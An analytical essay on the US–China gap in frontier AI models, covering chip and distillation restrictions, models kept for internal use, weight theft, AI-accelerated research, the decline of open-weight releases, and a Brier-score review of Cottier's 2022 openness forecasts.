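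Longer intervals between releases can increase a company's average lag, even if its models are no further behind when they come out. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the leaders at release. If every Moonshot model were that close at release and the leaders improved steadily, the company's best model would be about six months behind on average with six-month intervals and about nine months behind with 12-month intervals. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warns of a gap of up to nine months, which roughly agrees with these estimates. The gap for China as a whole would grow less if other Chinese companies released good models between Moonshot's releases.

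The rule may not cut off access completely, and it is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported on 26 November that the new restrictions were delaying Zhipu AI's next major model, GLM-5.5. The rule had been in force for only a week by then, so it can't have caused much of the delay unless Zhipu AI or its suppliers acted before it took effect.

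### Limits on distillation

Tighter limits on distillation should also widen the gap, since training on a stronger model's outputs probably saves followers a good deal of compute. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a lot to Chinese capabilities and is relatively easy to restrict.

The News International attributes GLM-5.5's delay partly to new blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes the chip rule and the blocks as affecting Chinese developers together. The timing makes it hard to tell how much each contributes.

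The simple model gives a rough check on Anthropic's forecast that the US could lead by 12 to 24 months in 2028 if it restricted both chips and distillation. If the follower learns half as much from the leader and nothing else changes, the gap after two years is about ten months. If the follower learns nothing from the leader, the gap is about 20 months. Anthropic's range is possible, but with these values, reaching it would require either a very effective crackdown or a large slowdown in Chinese companies' own research.

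### Models that leaders keep for internal use

Leading companies could keep their most powerful models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers, as Anthropic did at first with Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI noted in April that this would make it harder for followers to keep up.

In the simple model, if leading developers keep their newest three months of progress private, the true lag eventually grows by three months. The lag behind the best public model, which is the one usually measured, stays at six months. A stable public lag in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that followers were keeping up.

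Theft could erase the advantage of secrecy and reduce the gap to nearly zero in a day. Parrack points out that the American lead is illusory if China can take model weights or training secrets, and that companies are not on track to protect themselves against a government. The simple model includes only gradual learning, so a forecast should treat theft as a separate possibility.

### AI that speeds up its developers' research

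If leading developers have better AI and more chips to run it on, they can use it to speed up their research, which would widen the gap further. In April, Epoch AI described the gains as perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), a September podcast, Epoch researcher Denain discussed what OpenAI and Anthropic had published on whether AI progress would soon start to sustain itself. He was most struck that OpenAI researchers' spending on Codex, the company's coding agent, was doubling every month. This suggested that they found Codex valuable, though some may simply have switched from ChatGPT. He did not consider the published evidence strong proof that self-sustaining progress would start soon.

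Measuring the gap in months would understate the effect of such a speed-up. In the simple model, doubling the leader's speed raises the lag from six months to eight. But the leader now makes twice as much progress each month, so the gap in capability grows from six units to 16. If the follower's own research also doubles in speed, the lag returns to six months, but the gap in capability is 12 units, twice the original gap.

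Followers could also speed up their own research by using the leaders' models, if they have access. Keeping the best models internal would therefore reduce what followers can learn and deny them a research tool.

### Followers that stop releasing weights

The gap between leading models and open-weight models can grow even if followers keep up, because followers may stop releasing their weights. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay in favour of open models. By April 2026, Epoch AI was citing reports that Meta planned to keep its next model closed, and a later report that it would eventually offer open versions. Alibaba was also showing signs of moving toward closed releases.

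In early December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the frontier, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was nearly six months behind. If Chinese developers had stopped releasing weights before Kimi K3.1 Pro, the measured open-weight gap might have been almost twice as large, without any change in what companies could build.

### Cottier's 2022 forecasts

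Forecasts of how open developers will be go back further than forecasts that separate a follower's own research from what it learns from others. Cottier's study of GPT-3's followers ends with several predictions, most of them with probabilities.

| Prediction | Probability | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The top three language-model developers will be more closed on average in each later year than in 2022 | 70% | Right so far about methods |
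| Google will openly release fewer of its best language models | 65% | Right so far |
| For five years, at least one developer will be able to match the best results within a year and will spread its capabilities on purpose | 70% | Missed for GPT-4, right since mid-2024 |
| Groups with fewer resources will remain frustrated by their lack of access | 80% | Hard to judge |
| After five years, this deliberate openness will probably have declined substantially | Over 50% | Not due until the end of 2027 |

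Whether the first prediction was right depends on what counts as closed. Cottier was right about methods. OpenAI and Google published detailed method papers for GPT-3 and PaLM but reveal much less about their recent models. Hosted access, however, has become more open. Nobody outside Google could use PaLM when it was announced, whereas the public can now use most leading models through an app or an API.

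The third prediction is the hardest to judge right or wrong. Open-weight developers missed Cottier's one-year limit by a few months for GPT-4 but have met it since Llama 3.1 405B. Cottier named Meta as a likely candidate for this role, but Chinese companies have since taken it over.

A Brier score measures the accuracy of such forecasts as the average of (probability − outcome)<sup>2</sup>, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Cottier gets 0.10 if his first three predictions are counted as correct, but 0.23, hardly better than guessing, if the third is counted as wrong because of GPT-4. Three related predictions are too few to judge a forecaster, and none of their outcomes is final.

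Cottier's forecast of the size of the gap was less accurate. He expected the leading developers to stay more than two years ahead of others, though he did not say which others he meant. Outsiders had waited about two years for weights comparable to GPT-3's. His forecast may still be right for university groups, but it greatly overestimated the lead over open-weight developers.

He said deliberate openness might decline after 2027, either because leaders could get too far ahead for anyone to replicate their models or because followers could decide that releasing weights had become too dangerous. The measured gaps don't yet support the first reason. Zhipu AI's short delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights is at most an early sign of the second.
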